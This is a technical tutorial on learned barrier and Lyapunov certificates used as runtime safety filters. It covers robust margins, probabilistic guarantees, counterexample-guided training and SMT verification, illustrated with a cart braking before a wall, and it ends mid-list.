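# Learned barrier and Lyapunov certificates verified offline and used as online safety filters

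## What is proved once and what is computed at every step

A safety filter sits between a machine's controller and its motors, brakes or control surfaces. At every control step it reads the machine's state and the controller's proposed action. If the action is harmless, the filter passes it on; otherwise, the filter replaces it. The controller can be anything, including a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016 the system rolled a jet level and pulled it out of a dive after its student pilot passed out in a turn.

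Whether an action is harmless depends on everything that can happen afterwards. In the same article's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no action will stop it in time. A filter could simulate the future at every step, or engineers could do most of the work in advance by finding a certificate, a function of the state whose properties, once proved over a region of states, imply that the system stays safe or settles where it should. They prove these properties once, offline, for a stated model of the machine. At run time, the filter only evaluates the function and checks one inequality at the current state. People can write certificates by hand for simple machines, but for harder ones researchers now train small neural networks as certificates and check them with a verification program.

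### State, action and invariance

The state x is the list of numbers that, together with the actions still to come, fixes what the machine will do: for a vehicle, its position and velocity. The action u is whatever the controller sets, say an acceleration or a torque, and it lies in a set U of values that the actuators can deliver. The physical system itself is the plant. Proofs concern a model of the plant, and most of the work on barrier functions uses a control-affine model:

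x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x' is the rate of change of the state. The uncontrolled term f(x) is that rate when the action is zero, and g(x) determines how strongly and in which direction each component of the action changes it. Both f and g may depend on x in complicated ways, but the action enters only linearly.

Let S be the safe set, the states in which nothing bad is happening. As in the car example, being in S does not guarantee staying there. A filter therefore needs a smaller set C inside S that is forward invariant, so that every trajectory that starts in C stays in C. C is control invariant if some choice of allowed actions gives it this property.

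To follow a function B along the motion one uses the chain rule. The gradient ∇B(x) lists how B changes with each component of the state, so

B' = ∇B(x)·f(x) + ∇B(x)·g(x)u.

Papers write the two terms in B's rate of change as L_f B and L_g B u, where L_f B and L_g B are called Lie derivatives. Computing this rate requires no simulation because it depends only on the current state and action.

### The barrier condition

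A control barrier function, or CBF, is a function B that is at least zero only on safe states and that some allowed action can always keep from falling too fast. In the form that Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use, the set C of states with B(x) ≥ 0 lies inside S, and for every x in C

sup over u in U of [∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u)] + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

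The supremum corresponds to the best allowed action. The function α is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, and a common choice is α(B) = γB for a positive constant γ. If the proof succeeds, C is the certified set.

Suppose the controller always picks an action that satisfies the inequality. On the edge of C, B and α(B) are both zero, so the inequality reduces to B' ≥ 0 and B cannot drop below zero. Nagumo proved the underlying theorem in the 1940s. Inside C the inequality is looser, and B may fall as the system moves towards danger. But if the system starts inside C and α(B) = γB, then B' ≥ −γB, so B stays at or above B(0)e^(−γt), which is always positive.

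Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, add two requirements. The controller must be Lipschitz continuous (a small change of state may change the action only in proportion), and ∇B must not vanish on the edge of C. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the theorem omitted the second requirement. Without it, a system can satisfy the inequality throughout C and still leave C. For example, take the system x' = 1, which no action can influence, with B = −x³ and α(s) = 3s^(2/3) for s ≥ 0. The left side of the inequality is −3x² + 3x² = 0 for every x ≤ 0, so the inequality holds throughout C, yet the system leaves C through x = 0, where ∇B vanishes. With a linear α, the exponential bound above prevents this for every start strictly inside C.

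The definitions also differ in where the inequality has to hold. Ames and colleagues require it on a domain that extends beyond C. B is negative on that part of the domain, and the inequality forces it to rise, so a system that noise pushes slightly out of C comes back. Vertovec and colleagues check the inequality only inside C, which proves that the system stays in C but not that it would return after being pushed out.

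In *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (2024), the condition is that for all x in C there exists a u that satisfies the inequality. Checking "for all x" is computationally demanding because C contains infinitely many states and no finite sample covers them, so a verification program has to reason about whole regions at once. Vertovec and colleagues express the task as one formula, which requires that every state in S either has B < 0 or satisfies the inequality, and that every state outside S has B < 0. The verified domain is the bounded region over which the program has proved this formula, and the proof does not apply outside it.

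Checking the "there exists u" part of the condition takes almost no computation because the dynamics are affine in u. If U is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each component of the action, a linear function of u is largest at a corner of the box. For each component, the program picks the upper limit if its coefficient in ∇B(x)·g(x) is positive and the lower limit if it is negative.

Online, the filter checks the condition only at the current state x. B(x), ∇B(x), f(x) and g(x) are known values there, so the condition becomes a single linear inequality in the action u. If the proposed action satisfies the inequality, the filter lets it through. If not, the filter usually applies the nearest action that does, which Ames and colleagues formulate as a small optimisation problem. The offline proof guarantees that such an action exists.

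### A cart braking before a wall

A cart at distance d from a wall approaches it at speed v, and the action is its acceleration, limited to 5 m/s² either way:

d' = −v, v' = u, −5 ≤ u ≤ 5.

The safe set is d ≥ 0. The distance itself will not do as a barrier function, since its derivative −v does not contain u, and a fast cart close to the wall is beyond help. Take instead

h = d − v²/(2b), with b = 4 m/s².

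A cart that brakes at b comes to rest within v²/(2b), so for an approaching cart h is the room left over after such a stop. Ames and colleagues give the general recipe: fix a backup manoeuvre, and let h be the smallest clearance that occurs along it. Wherever h ≥ 0, d is at least v²/(2b) and hence at least zero, so the certified set lies inside the safe set. Differentiating gives

h' = d' − (v/b)v' = −v − vu/b.

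For an approaching cart, the best action is the hardest braking available, u = −a, which gives h' = v(a/b − 1). If a is at least b, h' is zero or more. Since α(h) is also zero or more throughout C, the condition holds at every such state. A retreating cart has negative v, and with u = 0 its h' is positive, so the condition holds there too. These two cases complete the offline proof. With a = 5 and b = 4, the best action for an approaching cart gives h' = v/4, slightly more than the condition requires. If the brakes could reach only 3 m/s², h' would be −v/4, and the condition would fail at every state on the edge of C where the cart is still approaching.

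Hobbs and colleagues work through the same example with a braking limit of 1. Their function for an approaching car is twice this h with b = 1, and it defines the largest control-invariant set because it assumes full braking. Choosing b = 4 when 5 is available excludes part of the largest set. At 8 m/s the cart can stop within 6.4 m, but h requires 8 m.

The proof has to include the actuator limits. The definition in *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* lets u take any real value, so b = 100 would pass just as b = 4 does. With b = 100, the certified set would include a cart doing 20 m/s at 2 m from the wall, which needs 40 m to stop. A filter built on that set would command more braking than the cart can produce. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026)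 studies this failure, in which safety and actuator constraints conflict and the filter's optimisation problem has no solution.

For the online side, let α(h) = h, that is, γ = 1 per second. The inequality −v − vu/4 + h ≥ 0 then rearranges to u ≤ 4(h/v − 1). At a speed of 8 m/s this gives:

| Distance d (m) | h (m) | Largest acceleration the filter allows (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 |
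| 10 | 2 | −3 |
| 8 | 0 | −4 |

If the controller outputs u = 0 (coasting), the filter leaves it unchanged at distances down to 16 m. At 10 m, the filter replaces it with braking at 3 m/s².

The cart example shows why the continuity condition is needed. When the cart stands still against the wall, d and v are both zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and allows every action, including full throttle. A continuous controller cannot choose full throttle there, because it must brake at 4 m/s² or more on the edge of C at speeds just above zero, and continuity rules out a jump from that braking to full throttle.

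The cart example fits on half a page because h is a handwritten formula that anyone can check. In practice, h is a trained network. The online step hardly changes, since the network's gradient comes from the same backpropagation used in training. The offline proof took two lines of algebra for the cart, but it becomes the main difficulty for a network.

### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function is used to show that a system stays safe. Control theory has an older tool, the Lyapunov function V, for showing that a system reaches a target state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) states the conditions on V for a system with a fixed controller, x' = f_c(x), and a target state at which the system can rest. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and V' = ∇V(x)·f_c(x) is never positive. If V' is strictly negative everywhere except at the target,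 the system converges to it.

Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy. Because V cannot rise, a trajectory that starts with V ≤ c never leaves the set of states where V ≤ c. These sets shrink to the target as c falls to zero, so the target is stable. The trajectory also converges to the target. If V levelled off at some positive value instead, the trajectory would stay for ever in a closed, bounded ring of states that excludes the target. But V falls at no less than some fixed positive rate on that ring, so the trajectory would have to leave it in finite time, a contradiction.

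Hobbs and colleagues give an example simple enough to check. A unit mass has position x₁ and velocity x₂, its controller applies u = −x₁ − x₂, and the Lyapunov function is V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². Without actuator limits, V' = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative except when the mass is at rest at the origin. The set V ≤ 1 fits inside the square where position and velocity are both within ±1, so B = 1 − V is a barrier function for that square.

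Dawson and colleagues state the theorem for the whole state space, but a verification program checks only a bounded domain. Near the boundary of that domain, V can decrease along a trajectory even as the trajectory leaves the domain. The guarantee therefore covers only states inside a level set of V that lies entirely within the verified domain.

Any Lyapunov function yields barrier functions in this way, one for each level c. Ames and colleagues argue that Lyapunov functions are stricter than safety requires, because they never let the system move outwards across a level set, even deep inside C. The barrier condition lets B decrease while it is positive, but it does not guarantee progress, and a robot that stands forever in front of an obstacle satisfies it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a CBF filter does not in general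 preserve the stability of the controller it corrects, and can create new equilibria, some of them attracting.

### One controller or any controller

In the Lyapunov example, the controller was fixed before the proof began. A barrier certificate is likewise a barrier function proved for one closed loop. Researchers introduced barrier certificates in the 2000s to verify systems without a free input. They often use the reverse sign, so that safe states have values of zero or less. A CBF, despite the similar name, leaves the choice of action open. In the same way, a control Lyapunov function requires only that some allowed action makes V fall.

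Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) build a filter on a closed-loop certificate in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. They work in discrete time and verify a network V for one backup policy, a standard linear feedback law clipped to the actuator range. They prove that every state with V ≤ 0 is safe and that the backup policy takes any such state to another with V ≤ 0. Online, the filter computes the next state under the proposed action. It allows the action if V ≤ 0 at that state and otherwise applies the backup policy for that step. Safety follows by induction because both choices lead to a state with V ≤ 0. The argument assumes that the fitted network on which they ran the verifier matches the real closed loop throughout the certified set.

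Any policy can control the system, but the proof supports only one correction, which is switching to the verified backup. A gentler backup needs a new certificate. Suppose the cart's backup brakes at 4 m/s², the control step is 0.1 s, and the cart starts at 10 m and 8 m/s with a controller that commands coasting. The first step leads to 9.2 m and h = 1.2, and the second to 8.4 m and h = 0.4, so the filter allows both. The third would lead to h = −0.4, so the filter brakes at the full 4 m/s². The CBF filter would already have applied 3 m/s² at 10 m. Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching filters can chatter between the two controllers, which wears actuators and makes the ride unpleasant.

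If B' ≥ −α(B) holds under a controller whose actions all lie in U, then B also meets the CBF condition, because the best allowed action does at least as well. But a CBF filter needs f and g separately, and the closed-loop model that Clement and colleagues verified does not provide them because u no longer appears in it. Conversely, proving that B is a CBF does not show that a given controller is safe without the filter.

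### Unverified policies inside verified filters

The proof of a CBF does not involve the controller, which makes the method interesting for AI. The controller can be a large learned policy that nobody knows how to verify, and its developers can retrain it without repeating the proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the same division of labour for AI systems in general. They call for a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. For the cart, the model is the two equations of motion with their limits on u, the specification is d ≥ 0, and the proof is a few lines of calculus. Their scheme also does not depend on how developers produced the AI system.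 Their examples include household robots and medical advice, for which nobody can yet write down an f, a g or an S, and they concede that specifications get harder to write as the setting becomes more open-ended. A braking cart is about the easiest case, and even for systems of that kind Hobbs and colleagues caution that a large enough gap between model and machine invalidates the guarantee.

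## Fixing the model, the operating domain and the margins

A proof about a certificate holds for one written specification. If the cart's brakes turn out to deliver 4 m/s² instead of the specified 5, the verification program has to start again. Vertovec and colleagues call the effort of verification arguably the main drawback of neural CBFs, so engineers have good reason to settle six choices before training.

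| Choice | Entry for the cart | What it commits the proof to |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | d' = −v, v' = u + w | Plants that obey these two equations for some allowed w |
| Action limits | u between −5 and 5 m/s² | A safe action within these limits; weaker brakes void the proof |
| Disturbance set | w between −1 and 1 m/s² | Every w in this range, even one that stays at its worst |
| Unsafe states | d < 0 | Contact with the wall and no other harm, such as braking too harshly for the load |
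| Verified domain | d from 0 to 60 m, v from −12 to 12 m/s | States inside this box |
| Kind of guarantee | Deterministic | No allowed run reaches the wall |

The new term w stands for anything that changes the cart's acceleration apart from the action. A downhill slope of just under 6 degrees, for example, adds about 1 m/s².

### The robust condition

Let the plant obey x' = f(x) + g(x)u + e, where f and g are the model and e is whatever the model misses. Suppose the length of e, its Euclidean norm, never exceeds ε. Then B changes at the rate

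B' = ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + ∇B(x)·e.

Nobody can compute the last term in advance, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it. The dot product of two vectors is never below minus the product of their lengths, so ∇B(x)·e ≥ −ε‖∇B(x)‖. To guarantee B' ≥ −α(B) for every allowed e, it is therefore enough that

∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ ε‖∇B(x)‖.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) defines a robust CBF by this inequality, which some allowed action must satisfy at every state in the domain. If e can point in any direction, the margin cannot be smaller, because an error of length ε directly against ∇B uses up all of it. On the edge of C, where α(B) is zero, dividing by ‖∇B‖ shows that some action must move the model into C at a speed of at least ε. Multiplying B by ten therefore does not make the condition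 easier to satisfy.

The filter has to enforce the same inequality online. For the cart, w enters only the equation for v, so the margin for an approaching cart is v/4 (with b = 4 and w up to 1). The filter's rule becomes

u ≤ 4(h/v − 1) − 1.

On the boundary of the certified set, this gives u ≤ −5, the cart's maximum braking. The certificate can tolerate an acceleration error of up to 1 m/s², the difference between the 5 m/s² of braking available and the 4 m/s² used in h.

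Suppose the engineers included the margin in the proof but not in the filter. At 8 m from the wall and 8 m/s, the filter would command 4 m/s² of braking, the slope would reduce that to 3 m/s², and h would initially fall below zero at a rate of 2 m/s. If the slope persisted and the controller kept commanding acceleration, the filter would brake harder as h fell, but the cart would still hit the wall at about 2.8 m/s. Including a margin in the filter but not in the proof is also a mistake, because it can leave the filter with an inequality that no available action satisfies.

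A larger margin shrinks the certified set. If w can reach 1, 2 or 3 m/s², the certificate must be based on only 4, 3 or 2 m/s² of braking, and the distance it requires at 12 m/s grows from 14.4 m with no error to 18, 24 or 36 m. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) proposes judging the quality of learned certificates by volume, meaning the size of the set in which the guarantee holds relative to the states of interest. Over the approaching half of the cart's domain, an error bound of 3 m/s² raises the excluded share from 8% to 20%. The same bound more than doubles the clearance required at top speed, which the volume figure doesn't show, so the certificate also needs to be checked at the states where the machine actually works.

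### Choosing the error bound

A single norm bound on the model error across the whole state can be wrong because it can allow physically impossible errors. Suppose the cart's specification allowed any error vector of length up to 0.5 across both equations. When the cart is stationary and touching the wall, h = 0 and the left side of the robust condition is zero for every action, but the right side is 0.5, so the condition fails. On the edge of the certified set, it fails at all approach speeds below about 2.3 m/s. The bound allows a stationary cart to drift towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, which is impossible because d' = −v is the definition of speed. Allowing error only in the acceleration equation removes the problem.

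Physical parameters give a still tighter description. Suppose the uncertainty comes from the payload, and a commanded acceleration u produces θu, with θ between 0.8 and 1.2. The error is at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 m/s², so the earlier bound on w covers it. But a wrong mass has no effect on a coasting cart, whereas the bound on w adds the same margin at every action. With the parameter range, the filter checks the condition at the worst θ for the action in question. At 8 m/s the largest accelerations it allows are:

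| Distance d (m) | Exact model (m/s²) | θ from 0.8 to 1.2 (m/s²) | w from −1 to 1 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | −3 | −3.75 | −4 |
| 8 | −4 | −5 | −5 |

Both descriptions certify the same set, since both leave 4 m/s² of guaranteed braking. A filter that uses the parameter range interferes less inside that set, but the range does not cover a slope. A plant with both kinds of error needs a condition that covers both, such as the one in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025).

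Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, handle unknown parameters by adding them to the state. The mass becomes a coordinate that stays constant during a run. Existing certificate methods then apply to the enlarged system, but verification has to cover one more dimension for each parameter. When Mallik and Žikelić prove that a safe strategy exists, that strategy may depend on the parameter's value, so whoever runs it must know the value. A filter that cannot measure the payload's mass needs a single action that works for every mass. Full braking is such an action for the cart, but there is none for a plant that must steer left when heavy and right when light.

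The bound ε is the hardest number to justify. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that it depends on where the system operates and is usually unknown, and that estimates from data tend to be too low. Conformal prediction is one statistical remedy. The engineers record the largest model error in each of, say, 99 test runs and take the 95th smallest as ε. The model error in a new run under the same controller then stays within ε with probability at least 95%.

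Installing the measured error bound ε in the filter changes the controller, and the model error can then exceed ε. In an example from the same paper, the model is x' = u, the plant is x' = −(1 + x)u, and the safe states are x ≥ 0. The test controller always applies the same negative u, which moves the plant away from the boundary, so every test run is safe. The filter, which uses the model, then requires u ≥ ε at x = 0, and this input moves the plant out of the safe set. The model error at that point is 2ε. The paper's solution is to update the filter in small steps and allow for how much the error can grow at each step.

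### Random disturbances and supermartingales

For a noisy system a hard bound on the disturbance may not exist, or may be so large that nothing remains of the certified set. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, call worst-case reasoning unreasonably conservative in many such settings, since it can count runs that have probability zero. The alternative is to bound the probability of an accident. The functions used for this have the opposite sign to a CBF: B is small where the system is safe. In discrete time the conditions are

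- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
- E[B(next state) | current state x] ≤ B(x) at every safe state x.

A supermartingale certificate is named after the supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. A system that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀).

To prove this, we freeze the process at the first unsafe state it enters. The expected value of B after k steps is still at most B(x₀). B is at least 1 in runs that have become unsafe by then and at least 0 in the others, so the probability of becoming unsafe within k steps is at most B(x₀) for every k.

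Suppose gusts of wind move a parked cart 1 m every second, away from a wall with probability 2/3 and towards it with probability 1/3. If d is the cart's distance from the wall in metres, the function B = 2^(−d) equals 1 at the wall, and its expected next value is (2/3)(B/2) + (1/3)(2B) = B. The probability that B ever reaches 1 is therefore at most its starting value, so a cart that starts 5 m from the wall never touches it with probability at least 1 − 1/32, or about 96.9%.

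If a buffer stands 20 m from the wall, a cart at 20 m stays there when a gust pushes it away from the wall. The expected B then rises slightly at the buffer, by 2^(−20)/3, and the condition fails. The cart will eventually hit the wall, so no useful guarantee can hold for all time. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) uses a weaker condition that still applies. Expected B may rise by at most β per step, and B is at most γ on the initial states. The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least 1 − (γ + βH). For the cart with the buffer, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, is about 93.7%.

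Mathiesen and colleagues point out that a finite horizon is unavoidable when the noise has unbounded support, as Gaussian noise does, because such a system eventually enters the unsafe region with probability 1. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, do prove an infinite-horizon bound for a system driven by Gaussian noise, but they assume that the noise vanishes at the target state. Their bound is 1 − V(x₀)/c for staying in the level set V < c. In continuous time the expected rate of change of V is

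∇V·f + ½ tr(σᵀ(∇²V)σ),

where σ scales the noise and ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives. The condition therefore involves the curvature of V. It requires a network with continuous second derivatives, which excludes the common piecewise-linear ones, so this choice also has to come before training.

These figures are lower bounds, as *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) stresses, so a low figure may reflect only a poor certificate. On a vehicle model, Mathiesen and colleagues obtained a bound of 87% with a neural barrier, while polynomial barriers gave 0% or exhausted the computing budget. Mallik and Žikelić note that their probabilistic rule contains the term 1/(1 − p), so it fails when the required probability p is exactly 1. They recommend an ordinary barrier function in that case.

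"Safe with probability 95%" can also mean different things depending on what is random. In the work of Mathiesen and colleagues, the noise is random and the bound holds from every initial state. In the work of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the plant is deterministic and the initial state is random, so the same 5% of initial states may fail every time. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, guarantees based on sampling need both a violation rate and the probability that this rate is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative.

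### Leaks through the edge of the domain

The cart's verified domain ends at 12 m/s. At that speed and 40 m from the wall, the cart has h = 40 − 18 = 22, which is far from the edge of the certified set. With α(h) = h, the filter allows accelerations up to 4(22/12 − 1) = 3.33 m/s², or 2.33 m/s² with the margin for w. The cart can therefore speed up and leave the verified domain while h is still well above zero.

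The handwritten h happens to work at any speed, but a network trained on speeds up to 12 m/s can output any value at 13 m/s, where the real brakes may also be weaker than the model assumes. The proof covers only states in both C and the domain. This overlap is bounded by the curve h = 0 and parts of the sides of the box. The barrier condition keeps the state from crossing the curve, but not from leaving through the sides.

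One remedy is a second barrier for speed, 12 − v. Including the margin for w and again setting α equal to its argument gives the condition u ≤ 11 − v, so at 12 m/s the filter brakes at 1 m/s² or more. The far end of the track and the limit on reversing speed need barriers too. The barriers must be verified together, because the filter needs a single action that satisfies all their conditions. In this example, full braking against the direction of motion always satisfies them.

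The other remedy is to make the certified set C lie strictly inside the domain. A continuous trajectory would then have to leave C before reaching the edge of the domain, and the barrier condition prevents it from leaving C. Raising the threshold on the cart's h does not achieve this, because the set h ≥ c is unbounded in both distance and speed. For a learned function B, the engineers can add the requirement that B < 0 on every side of the box to the formula to be verified.

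*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Serry, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the largest level set of a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx that fits inside the box. The set V ≤ c extends √(c(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) from the origin in coordinate i, and this must not exceed the distance to the nearer side of the box. For the unit mass with V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² and sides at ±1, the largest c is 1.09. The verification conditions may limit c further. In one of the paper's examples, an oscillator, the box allowed levels up to 85.43, but the solver could confirm the decrease of V and the safety constraint only up to 11.14.

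A system that moves in discrete steps can jump out of the domain in a single step. For their neural Lyapunov functions, Serry and colleagues therefore also prove that from every state in the ring they check, the next state lies in the domain. Noise makes such jumps harder to exclude. Mathiesen and colleagues stop the process when it leaves the domain, but the conditions they list require B ≥ 1 only at unsafe states inside it. A specification should also require B ≥ 1 everywhere outside the domain, because otherwise a jump from a safe state directly out of the domain may not count against the bound.

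### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can put the following questions to a specification before anyone trains a network.

1. Does the error bound apply separately to each equation, with no error in those that hold by definition?
2. Are the action limits what the actuators deliver in their worst permitted condition, for instance with hot brakes or a low battery?
3. Did the engineers measure the model error under the filter they will deploy, with its final margin? If not, what limits the change in error when that filter takes over?
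4. For every combination of parameters, can the filter find a safe action without knowing their values?
5. Do the proof and the filter's code use the same model, margin, α and action limits?
6. Does the unsafe set include every outcome that the operators would call an accident, and does it allow for the machine's physical size?
7. What stops the state at each side of the verified domain? If the answer is several barriers, does the proof show that one action satisfies them all?
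8. Does the certified set contain the states in which the machine has to start and work? If the cart must travel at 12 m/s when it is 17 m from the wall, a certificate that requires 18 m is useless, however sound its proof.
9. If the guarantee is probabilistic, what is random, over which horizon does the bound hold, and what is the bound at the end of the longest mission?
10. Are there separate margins for the time between control steps and for errors in the measured state? *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a CBF filter requires the true state.
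11. Which measurement would reveal that the plant has exceeded an assumed bound, and what does the machine do then?

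## Training a candidate and checking it with a solver

Gradient descent can fit a network to the specified conditions at sampled states, but this does not prove that the conditions hold at the states in between. Proving that they hold everywhere takes a solver, which needs a candidate function to check. The usual method therefore alternates between training and checking, and adds any counterexamples the solver finds to the training data. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) used this method to train a Lyapunov function and a controller together. The software tool Fossil applies it to many kinds of certificate, and *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) extended the tool to discrete-time models and controller design.

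### The counterexample loop

Computer scientists call the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. It has five steps.

1. Sample states from the verified domain.
2. Train the candidate by gradient descent on a loss that measures how badly it violates the conditions at the samples.
3. Ask a solver for a state anywhere in the domain that violates a condition.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, stop. The candidate is now a certificate.
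5. Otherwise add the violating state, the counterexample, to the samples and return to step 2.

Suppose the candidate for the cart is h = d − v²/(2b), where b is the only trainable number, and training starts at b = 5. Since only 4 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, the robust condition for an approaching cart is h ≥ v(1 − 4/b). With b = 5, this condition fails where h is between 0 and v/5, a strip at most 2.4 m wide along the edge of the certified set. The strip fills 1% of the domain, so 100 random samples have a 37% chance of missing it, in which case the loss is zero. But under the worst disturbance, a cart that starts in the strip at 12 m/s and 14.4 m from the wall hits the wall at 5.4 m/s, even with full braking.

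Violations get harder to find as the candidate improves. At b = 4.1 the strip fills 0.12% of the domain, and even 1,000 random samples will all miss it with probability 30%. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends its first training stage when the violation rate is below 1% and the set of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. That is a reasonable point to start refining a candidate, but as the cart with b = 5 shows, a candidate with a 1% violation rate can still allow a crash.

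Solver calls are slow, so it helps to search for counterexamples with a faster method first. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) runs a gradient search of 60 small steps, each in a direction that increases the violation, and then calls the solver. Counterexamples from both searches go into the training set. The method produced a verified controller and Lyapunov function for a chaotic system, each a network with one hidden layer of 80 neurons. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) acknowledges that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive, but reports that it works on many different problems. Imprecise training does not make the proof less valid, because the proof depends only on the final weights.

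### What the loss measures

For a Lyapunov function V with N samples, Chang and colleagues minimise

L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V'(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

A sample adds to the loss only if V is negative or rising there. Every true Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does the useless function V = 0. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) rule out V = 0 by adding margins to the loss. They penalise V wherever it is below a small ε₁, and V', the rate of change of V under the worst disturbance, wherever it exceeds −ω(x) − ε₂. Here ω(x) is the rate of decrease they intend to prove. The margins also allow for how V behaves between samples. They recommend starting with large margins and reducing them during training.

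For barrier functions, Zhang, Qin and colleagues, in *SEEV*, a method presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, use one term for the sign of B and one for its rate of change. The sign term is

L_c = a₁ · mean of max(0, ε − B(x)) over samples where the system must be able to start
  + a₂ · mean of max(0, ε + B(x)) over unsafe samples.

Without the first line, a function that is negative everywhere would do, and its certified set would be empty. For the rate of change, a small optimisation problem at each sample looks for an allowed action u with

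∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + r ≥ 0.

The loss penalises the slack r, which is positive if no allowed action keeps B from falling. It also penalises the distance between u and the action the controller would have chosen.

A function can meet every condition and still have a tiny certified set, so many losses also reward a larger set. Chang and colleagues add the average of ‖x‖ − kV(x) over the samples, where the tunable constant k controls how quickly V grows with distance from the target. Wei and colleagues penalise the spread of V over the boundary of the domain, because a level set can fill most of the domain only if V has nearly the same value all along the boundary. On an inverted pendulum, their certified set covers 72% to 75% of the domain. They measured 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues and 23% for a standard linear controller with a quadratic V.

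### When the loop does not end

The loop is not guaranteed to stop. The specification may be impossible to meet, or the network may be too small to represent any valid certificate. Training can also fail when the network can represent a valid certificate, because gradient descent may fix one counterexample while creating worse ones.

This can happen even with the cart's single parameter. Suppose the solver returns the worst violation at b = 5, which is at 14.4 m and 12 m/s. The violation there is v(1 − 4/b) − h = 24/b − 2.4, so gradient descent raises b. A larger b increases h, which places the state deeper inside the certified set, where the condition is looser. At b = 10 the violation is gone, but the certified set now includes a cart moving at 12 m/s only 7.2 m from the wall, and that state is the next counterexample. Its violation is 24/b + 4.8, which falls as b rises but never reaches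 zero. If training uses only such states, b grows indefinitely, although b = 4 would have passed.

The loss that Zhang and colleagues use avoids this problem because it penalises any decrease in B, whereas the barrier condition lets B fall at a rate of up to α(B). The cart's violation becomes v(1 − 4/b), and gradient descent lowers b to 4. But the stricter loss also penalises valid functions that have to fall somewhere inside C.

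Zhang and colleagues measured how often their loop succeeds by testing four network shapes on each of two systems, with three random seeds per combination, and stopping after 50 training epochs. With counterexamples in the training data, 12 of the 24 runs produced a certificate, compared with 1 of 24 without them. Even with counterexamples, one network shape failed on all three seeds for an eight-dimensional system. In a separate test on one network, which varied the weight on the loss term L_c, no run succeeded at 1 or 10, and all runs succeeded at 100 and 200.

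Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, train a Lyapunov function V once, without retraining, on a 50 × 50 grid of states. The loss counts how many grid points the certified set would contain. The solver then checks a small square around each of these points. If a square contains a violation, they delete its grid point and all grid points with a higher V. This process always ends, though it could in principle leave very few points. In their two experiments, the violations lay at the border of the set. The remaining squares do not exactly form a level set, so the guarantee strictly covers only the largest level set of V that fits inside them.

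*PolarNet* (2026) describes another group of methods, which train without searching for counterexamples. They estimate the region from which the system converges, sample that region and a band around it, and let the estimate grow. A solver must still check the results afterward before anyone can rely on them as proofs.

### What the solver's answer proves

An SMT solver, short for satisfiability modulo theories, decides whether a logical formula has a solution, in this case over the real numbers. The statement to prove begins with "for all x", so the engineers negate it and ask the solver for a single violating state. Chang and colleagues use the formula

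‖x‖² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V'(x) ≥ 0),

with x restricted to the verified domain. If the formula has no solution, V meets both conditions everywhere in the domain except possibly in a small ball around the target.

For a control barrier function, the negation is "there is a state at which every allowed action fails". If the allowed actions form a box, the solver only has to consider the best corner. For the cart, the solver checks whether any approaching state in the domain has h ≥ 0 and v(4/b − 1) + h < 0.

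Formulas that contain functions such as the sine have no general exact decision procedure. dReal, the solver in most of this work, therefore accepts a small numerical tolerance δ and gives one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the formula has no solution. This is a proof of the certificate's conditions.
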